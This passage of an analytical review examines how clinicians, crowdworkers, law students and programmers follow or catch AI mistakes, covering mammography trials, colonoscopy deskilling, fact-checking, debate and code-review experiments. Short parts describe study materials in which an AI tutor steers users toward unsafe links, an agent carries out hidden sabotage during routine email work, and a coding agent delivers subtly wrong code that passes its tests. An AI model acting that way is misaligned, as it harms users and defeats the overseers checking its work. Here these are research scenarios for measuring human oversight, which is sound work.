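These results provide little evidence about whether either order helps physicians catch mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report results separately for right and wrong advice. Since the AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, any arrangement that made them rely on it more would probably have raised their scores. In AI-second cases, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell 8% of the time after the physician saw the AI's answer and rose 36% of the time. The falls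 are the closest thing to a measure of harm, but some may have come from physicians' second thoughts rather than from wrong advice.

The trial also found that the AI-second order let the physician's answers sway the model. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. But in a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answers.

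The model may therefore repeat a physician's mistake as a second opinion and make the physician more confident in it. This seems simple to fix by having the software run the model's analysis before the model receives the physician's answers, and show that analysis only after the physician has answered.

### How much right advice people refuse

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) gives the clearest figures on the downside of answering first. It pooled simulations in which over 300 medical professionals read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and three kinds of endoscopy images. They always answered before seeing advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases and otherwise switched to the AI's.

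The pooled figures also give a rough estimate of how people responded to right and wrong advice, shown here per 100 disagreements.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 7 |
| Kept their own answer | 39 | 33 |

So they abandoned about one in six of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and rejected nearly two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. The AI contradicted people in 27% of cases, so the estimated net gain of 14 right answers per 100 disagreements would raise accuracy by about four points, close to the 3.5 points in the paper's pooled analysis.

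Cabitza and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice is the bigger problem and that automation bias was negligible. The first conclusion is well supported for this order of work. The second depends on their measure, which compares how often people gave in to wrong advice with how often they resisted it. A strongly negative value means only that people resisted much more often than they gave in. An overseer who abandons one in six correct objections still lets through many mistakes they had already caught.

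The simulations had no group that saw the AI's advice first, so they can't show how much answering first contributed. The Beijing experiment allows a rough comparison because its clinicians saw the advice from the start. They lost about 24% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, but rejected only about 3% of the advice that would have corrected them. Taken at face value, this suggests that answering first protects slightly better against wrong advice but loses most of the benefit of right advice. But the Beijing clinicians' AI was right more often, and they gave their unaided answers in a separate session, so some of the apparent corrections were probably ordinary variation.

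The protection can be even smaller within a single experiment. Pesapane's radiologists abandoned a third of their correct readings even when they had recorded them before seeing the wrong advice. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that people and AI did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Because that finding is about overall performance, it is more relevant to whether a delay harms performance than to whether it protects against wrong advice.

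The share of corrective advice that experts rejected varied widely between Cabitza's settings. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans rejected over 80% of the advice that would have corrected them, while the seven orthopaedic specialists who read spinal X-rays rejected only about a quarter. Yet both groups abandoned only about one in eight of their right answers after wrong advice. The spinal group made just 84 decisions, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests experts can accept most useful corrections without following more of the AI's mistakes.

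## What the use of AI in clinics shows

Experts can follow some of an AI's mistakes and still do better with it than without it, and in breast screening they apparently do. According to Sánchez, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials. These trials took place in working clinics, with real patients and an AI that was usually right, so they avoid the main weaknesses of the reader studies.

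### Sweden and Germany

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and only one read the rest. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists could see the score from the start. They looked at the images before the program displayed its marks, which it did only for scores of 8 or more.

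The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used that viewer.

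| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | Not compared | Not compared |

In both studies, screening with AI support found clearly more cancers without a clear increase in recalls. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the Swedish radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

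Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, are the best available measure of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted them for two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

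AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never have caused trouble. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and which doctors are more likely to treat unnecessarily. Even so, AI support did at least as well as a second radiologist on most measures and required much less work.

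### Were the Swedish radiologists swayed?

The Swedish trial relied on the AI influencing radiologists. Lång and colleagues wanted a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall a woman and a high score to make them more inclined to, which they describe as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They concluded in 2023 that the bias did no harm, because false positives had not increased. But a count of false positives doesn't include cancers that radiologists overlook because of a low score.

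The later count of interval cancers partly fills this gap. According to ecancer, 20 to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. That would be 16 to 25 of the 82 in the AI group, and the AI presumably gave some of those a high score. So low scores can't have led radiologists to miss many of the cancers that surfaced within two years, although slower-growing cancers may appear later.

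There is also some evidence that the radiologists did not simply obey the AI. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extremely high-risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the alarm was obviously false. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They rejected the other 301 alarms, but the analysis came too early to show whether they were right.

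### Two kinds of advice in the German viewer

PRAIM shows more about how radiologists responded to the AI, because the image-viewing software gave its two kinds of advice at different times. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the case list, before anyone read them. For the most suspicious examinations, it used a "safety net" that alerted radiologists only after they had judged the images and found nothing suspicious.

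The safety net therefore recorded the radiologist's judgement before showing the AI's advice. It displayed an alert in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is a little too strong.

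These counts also give a rough minimum for how often radiologists followed false alarms. Of the alerts they accepted, 873 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. If all 1,156 rejected alerts were false too, radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 false alarms, or 43%. If some rejected alerts were cancers, there were fewer false alarms and the share was higher. The share could be lower only if a fair number of the 873 women had undiagnosed cancers.

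This is less alarming than it sounds, because a radiologist who accepted an alert was only referring the case to a conference of colleagues, who then cleared about half of the women. Accepting a doubtful alert is reasonable when colleagues will review the case.

Reading with the tags is closer to the experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers missed cancers that the program had left unmarked. The AI also assessed the control group's mammograms, so it's possible to compare how many cancers radiologists in each group found among the examinations it classified as normal.

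| Examinations the AI tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. If the tag caused the whole difference, it led them to miss 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts. So radiologists could have missed nearly half of the detectable cancers that the AI tagged as normal, even though the programme as a whole did better.

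However, the tag may not have caused any of the difference. The counts are small enough for chance to explain much of it, and radiologists recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group, which is hard to explain if the tag reassured them. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use after seeing the tag. The AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious cases, so a radiologist who noticed something odd in an examination tagged "normal" may have switched to the other viewer, which would have moved that woman into the control group.

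The same habit affected the main comparison. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with AI and the rest without it, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The published rates, 6.7 and 5.7, include a statistical correction that the researchers adopted after they learned of the problem. They tested the correction thoroughly, but some of them work for Vara, which makes the software, and the randomised Swedish trial is stronger evidence.

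Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 57% fewer readings. Skipping these readings is attractive for a screening programme short of radiologists, but it would remove the only people who could catch a cancer in those examinations.

### An earlier technology that spread before the evidence

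Approval and wide use don't guarantee that software brings a benefit, as the older example of computer-aided detection (CAD) shows. CAD marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare began paying more for mammograms read with it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) notes that CAD then spread rapidly despite sparse evidence that it made radiologists more accurate.

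Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it. The readings came from 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer were no different with CAD, though radiologists found more in situ cancers (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*). All the mammograms dated from after 2003, by which time radiologists should have been used to the software (HealthDay, 2015). An earlier study by Fenton and colleagues also found that clinics detected more in situ cancers after introducing CAD, but no more invasive ones (described in Lång and colleagues).

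Radiologists may have gained nothing from CAD because they ignored it. One widely tested program placed about two marks on the average woman's mammograms, and since few women have cancer, nearly all of its marks were false. But CAD could also have helped radiologists on some cases and hurt them on others, with an average effect of zero.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, analysed a British trial in which fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD. The readers' average performance didn't change, but in about 28% of cases, a reader's two decisions differed. Much of this was probably ordinary variation. However, decisions about healthy women tended to improve with CAD when readers had been unsure, as if readers took a lack of marks as reassurance.

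The British trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues built a test with more of them. It had 30 healthy women and 30 cancers, only 10 of which CAD had marked correctly. Twenty readers judged these cases with CAD. They did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same cases without CAD.

| Cancers | Found by readers with CAD | Found by different readers without CAD |
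|---|---|---|
| 10 that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that CAD marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The two groups of readers had similar qualifications and experience, but the researchers could not assign them randomly. The readers with CAD also found fewer of the cancers that CAD had correctly marked, though the marks should have made those cancers easier to find. That difference could be chance, or these readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If a general reluctance accounts for nine of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers, it leaves the other 16 unexplained.

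The readers with CAD were told to read the images normally before looking at the marks. All of them had used the program in the British trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, compared with two-thirds in this test. Yet of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share as before. Five found it more useful than before because it made fewer distracting marks. Experts who use a program regularly may not notice when it gets much worse.

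Missed cancers of this kind may have cancelled out CAD's benefits in American clinics, but Lehman's comparison can't show whether they did, because it doesn't separate the cancers that CAD marked from those it didn't. We also can't predict from CAD how newer AI will perform. Lång and colleagues judge the newer AI to be better, and the Swedish trial used it in a different role, to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

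### Colonoscopy after the AI was switched off

Doctors may also become worse at spotting problems without AI once they are used to having it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after, 1,443 in all.

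Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

In Fortune (2025), Romańczyk says the result was a surprise and speculates that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as staffing, workload or the reasons patients came, could have lowered the detection rate. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma compared with younger patients. The study adjusted for age using only these two groups, so it would have missed a shift in age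 within either one.

Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that after AI was introduced, chance determined which colonoscopies used it. This weakens the objection that doctors kept the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, but it doesn't make the comparison between the periods before and after its introduction random.

Even if the AI caused the fall, doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program to point things out, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from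 working with the AI.

The Swedish trial allows a rough check for the same effect. Its 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had made them worse without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the same as the programme's usual rate before the trial. These figures show no sign of a loss like the one in Poland, although they don't rule out a small one.

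If clinicians' unaided ability fell, AI mistakes would become harder to catch and to study. Suppose radiologists once caught 70% of the cancers that a program misses, and now catch 55% when working without it and 40% when working with it. An experiment today would find a loss of 15 points, which is only half of the full 30-point loss.

### Why field data leave the following rate unknown

A hospital normally records the expert's final decision, and perhaps what the AI displayed. If the AI gave a woman a low score, a radiologist cleared her, and she later turned out to have cancer, the record can't show whether the radiologist would have spotted the cancer without the score.

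Large trials don't solve this problem. Suppose the AI in the Swedish trial gave low scores to 20 cancers that radiologists would have caught unaided. Good overseers who followed the AI on 20% of them would miss four, while poor overseers who followed it on 80% would miss 16, a difference of only 12 cancers. The trial's confidence interval for the number of interval cancers in the AI group runs from about 60 to 110, which is too wide to reveal that difference.

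To measure the following rate, a clinic would need to record the expert's judgement before the advice, exactly what the AI then displayed, and the final decision. It would also need to know what happened to the patients the expert cleared, which in breast screening takes two years or more. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up the women whose alerts radiologists rejected, which would show how many alerts were right. The German viewer could do the same for its "normal" tags if it hid them until the radiologist had recorded a judgement.

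In AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane advises radiologists to read the images before opening the AI's output and to write down every disagreement. Recording disagreements is of little use if radiologists see the AI's output first, because they may never know that they would have disagreed.

However, recording an answer first can make experts less open to advice, so the measured rate might not apply to colleagues who see the advice immediately. A clinic could avoid this problem by running the AI on every case but hiding its output on a random few. Comparing what experts catch with and without the output would show the AI's influence, and the hidden cases would reveal any decline in unaided ability. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists never saw the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case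 to the consensus conference by itself, so the radiologists' own judgements stayed on record.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist. The Swedish researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, but they planned to store the trial's images for later analysis. They could now run the AI on those mammograms to find the cancers it would have scored low, and compare how many of these the radiologists caught with how many low-scored cancers they caught in the AI group. Part of any difference would come from one reader instead of two, but random assignment would rule out the selection problems that affect the German figures.

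A trial of this size would still include few such cancers. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-supported screening due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At the Swedish control group's detection rate, radiologists would find about 3,500 cancers among that many women. If an AI wrongly cleared one in 20 of them, it would miss about 175. That would be enough for a useful estimate of how often radiologists let such mistakes through, provided somebody records what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

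## Experiments on people who check language model output

A fact-checker can often find out within minutes whether a chatbot's sentence is true, while a breast screening programme may need two years to discover that an AI missed a cancer. Experiments on language model output can therefore measure how well people judge the same material with and without an AI's help, which clinics rarely do. The drawback is that most participants are paid online workers, not specialists.

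### Ten versions of the same fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an AI assistant's work a checker should see. The Google DeepMind team hired workers through Prolific, choosing them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The workers read sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot and decided whether each was accurate. The researchers scored these decisions against labels that trained fact-checkers had already given all 1,918 sentences.

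The assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked the same sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied out relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average worker alone.

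The main experiment used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, so it made about 111 mistakes. One group of workers had no help from the assistant. Each of nine other groups saw a different part of its output, along with warnings that it could be wrong. The groups averaged 72 people, and nobody belonged to more than one.

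| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

With the reasoning and verdict on screen, workers gained about 15 points when the assistant was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's confidence made little difference. Workers who saw the verdict and confidence but no reasoning also did significantly worse than unaided workers on the assistant's mistakes. The confidence shown on these sentences never exceeded 62%, so wrong verdicts misled workers even when presented as not much more reliable than a coin toss.

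Workers who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided workers when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. No other display produced both results. One likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. Software had also confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word. The finding that these workers did no worse is slightly uncertain, because the data would also fit a loss of about five points when the assistant was wrong.

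At the rates in the table, however, checkers would give more right answers with the display that includes the verdict than with the quotations alone if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. A company that compared displays by average accuracy might then choose the one that leaves checkers least able to catch mistakes.

### What practice and pay changed

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with workers from the same pool, who by then had more practice at checking facts. About 470 people took part in each condition. On the 280 sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

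The earlier figures suggest why. A display that pulls people towards the AI's verdict helps when a right verdict corrects their mistake, but does harm when a wrong verdict overturns their right answer. Better workers have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn, so the same pull does them more harm. If so, seeing the AI's conclusion could harm skilled checkers the most, at least on cases that are hard for the AI.

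Practice may also explain part of the paper's best overall result. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and had workers with quotations decide the other 280 sentences by majority vote. This method got 91.3% of all labels right, compared with 89.3% when unaided workers decided those sentences. But the unaided workers came from the first round, and the workers with quotations could have practised since then. In the last round, the same method got 90.3% right with unaided workers and 90.5% with quotations, so the quotations may have contributed very little. The method also leaves about 125 of the assistant's 236 mistakes unchecked, because the assistant's confidence in those verdicts was above 62%.

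Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Some workers could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong from 61% to 67%, so it seems to have made them try harder. But workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unaided workers with the same bonus. Higher pay did make people accept fewer wrong answers in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because extra effort helps more when a mistake is easy to verify.

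### Two candidate answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the dermatology researchers), a follow-up under the same lead author, covered a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, specialised science and the detection of deceptive AI. The study again used Prolific workers, this time from a pool with experience of evaluating AI. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without these suggestions to 38.3% with them, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

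The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly. It was 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but people with the suggestions did no worse on the model's mistakes than people without them. A second suggestion could have helped on those questions, since it was sometimes right, but participants tended to fix on the first and discount the second even when the second was correct.

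The comparison group may also have had help from AI, since its members could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. If some of them picked up similar mistakes that way, the comparison would understate any harm from the suggestions.

In some questions, which were closer to the oversight of AI agents, participants read transcripts and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one set, a supposed tutor sometimes steered a user towards something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. When participants saw no suggestions, their majority answer was right for 83% of these transcripts, and the model was right for 82%.

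In another set of transcripts, an agent did routine work such as organising emails and sometimes also carried out hidden sabotage. Participants judged only 42% of these transcripts correctly, and the model judged 58% correctly. About two-thirds contained sabotage, so calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it was no help in choosing which answers to check.

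### Arguments for both answers

Supporters of debate hope that a judge who hears an AI argue for each side will be harder to mislead than one who hears a single case. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version by showing one of their ten groups of workers two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. When the assistant was wrong, these workers did about as well as unaided workers, so the second argument seems to have offset the first. But they also gained nothing when the assistant was right, and their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of any group. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so some workers may have ignored what it wrote.

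Recchia and colleagues got a more encouraging result in the first of two studies. They recruited 192 Prolific workers in Britain. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half also read the AI's arguments for both options before the conversation. The AI had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

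Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, still below the AI's 75%. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group that read both arguments did significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the four-point difference overall would amount to about 16 points on the AI's mistakes. The researchers had not planned to compare the groups on these questions, so the result needs repeating. The participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. Most people in the other group had trusted the AI more fully, and the AI was usually right.

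The researchers also examined how participants reached the right answer on questions the AI got wrong. Each of the 192 people had one such question.

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Did not reach the right answer | 120 |
| Exposed contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the chatbot | 40 |
| The chatbot supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| Already knew the answer, broke the rules, chose it by accident or learned nothing useful | 12 |

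Only about a fifth of the participants caught the mistake by questioning the chatbot. Participants gave 72 right answers, while tossing a coin would have produced about 96. Those who did catch the mistake through questioning often relied on the chatbot contradicting itself, which would not work on a model that gave consistent arguments for a wrong answer.

Debate looks better in earlier experiments partly because several of them compared it with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always trusted that adviser would be right only half of the time. A model in ordinary use argues for its own answer, which is usually right, so trusting it is much harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had done better than consulting a leading model of this kind.

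### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The questioners in the first study had no outside sources and spent about seven minutes on each question. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain through the job site Upwork and gave each 48 questions on the same subjects, spread over several weeks. Only a minority had professional experience in law or medicine. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of questions, written by the AI, that they could research to check its answer.

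The AI was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the list of suggested questions and 73% with it. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it. The lists may not have helped because they were poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

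Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants who found support for any one claim in the AI's explanation took it as support for the conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers also grew among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each question they got right.

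Another possibility is that web searches mislead everybody on the questions the AI got wrong. Ten other freelancers researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, but the researchers report only their accuracy across all questions, which was 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of the main groups. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The AI's answers may have raised the scores of the weakest freelancers and lowered those of the strongest, although ten people are too few to be sure. The second effect would matter more for oversight, because the strongest freelancers are the most likely to catch a mistake.

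### How an earlier success may have come about

Bowman and colleagues had reported a better result in 2022, when people who consulted a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out how. On exam-style factual questions, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A second set of data showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. If participants had been exposing the chatbot's mistakes through careful questioning, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

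With that strategy, a person can outscore both the model and their own unaided work without any skill at judging the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55. The model answers 65 correctly and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person uses their own knowledge on the 40 and the model's answers on the other 60, they will score 79. They correct all 14 of the model's mistakes on the questions they know and none of the other 21. The benefit shrinks as models make fewer mistakes on questions their users can answer, and it disappears when they make none.

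The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. On the study's reading comprehension questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### Law students and court files

Two experiments from 2026 tested people with some training in the work they were checking. The first concerned debt collection in Los Angeles. When a debt collector sues someone who doesn't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment, which awards the money without a trial. Court staff first have to check the file against a list of legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a file meets seven of these requirements and cites the passages that support each recommendation.

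After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases, with or without the tool by random assignment. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the tool alone 93%, and students with the tool 94%. Students with the tool were also about a quarter faster.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had avoided. This is one of the more reassuring results on human oversight. The tool was usually right, its mistakes arose naturally, and the study included an unaided group for comparison.

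Judging by the accuracy figures, students also rejected good advice. The tool made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations, and the students who used it still had about 90 in their final answers. If they caught more than half of the tool's mistakes, they must also have overruled a few dozen correct recommendations.

The citations probably helped, because comparing a date in the tool's explanation with the highlighted line in the file takes only seconds. The students also had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's staff have about four. The researchers don't say how many of the mistakes were false alarms and how many were defects that the tool missed, which tend to be harder to catch. Defects were also rare, with only six of the reviewed cases having one in the record of who had owned the debt. Students found three of those six whether or not they had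 the tool.

### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers did much worse at catching hidden mistakes. The 36 participants could all program in Python, and 23 rated their skill as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a planted mistake that passed the supplied tests. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

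The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This matches the medical evidence that knowledge protects people from wrong advice, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

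Nobody wrote the same code without the agent, so some participants might have made the same mistakes on their own. The result also depended heavily on the task. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden mistakes in one task and 8% in another.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also felt they had checked more thoroughly when they fixed it, though their confidence was about the same either way. Dissanayake and colleagues infer that perceived thoroughness is a better indicator of oversight quality than confidence is. But participants gave the ratings after each task, and anyone who has just found a mistake has reason to feel thorough. Repairing the code would also have taken some of the extra time.

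In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed its tests, and the researchers expected this to make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, but the evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people.

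Professional developers also rely on passing tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company. One shortcut they describe is treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### What lay checkers and medical experts leave untested

| Experiment | Participants | What they checked | Share of AI answers that were wrong |
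|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Prolific workers, about 72 per group | Single sentences | 40% |
| Xu and colleagues | 46 Prolific workers | Questions on which the AI was unsure | 62% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 Prolific workers | Questions with two options | 25% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 Upwork freelancers | Questions with two options | 25% |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Legal requirements in court files | 7% |
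| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python programmers | Short pieces of code | 67%, half of them hidden |

Few people in these experiments were specialists in what they were checking. Nearly everyone in the medical experiments was a specialist, but most of them judged one image or named one diagnosis at a time. An engineer who reviews a day of an agent's work needs specialist knowledge and also has to decide which parts of a long output to examine. Neither set of experiments measures how well people do this kind of review.

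Results from lay people may overstate how often specialists would miss mistakes. If experts resist wrong advice mainly by knowing the right answer, people who know little law and no Lojban should be especially easy to mislead. But a specialist can overlook mistakes in many more places in a long output than in a single X-ray. Remedies that help lay people may also not help specialists. Quotations helped inexperienced fact-checkers but not experienced ones, so they might do little for a specialist who already knows the sources.

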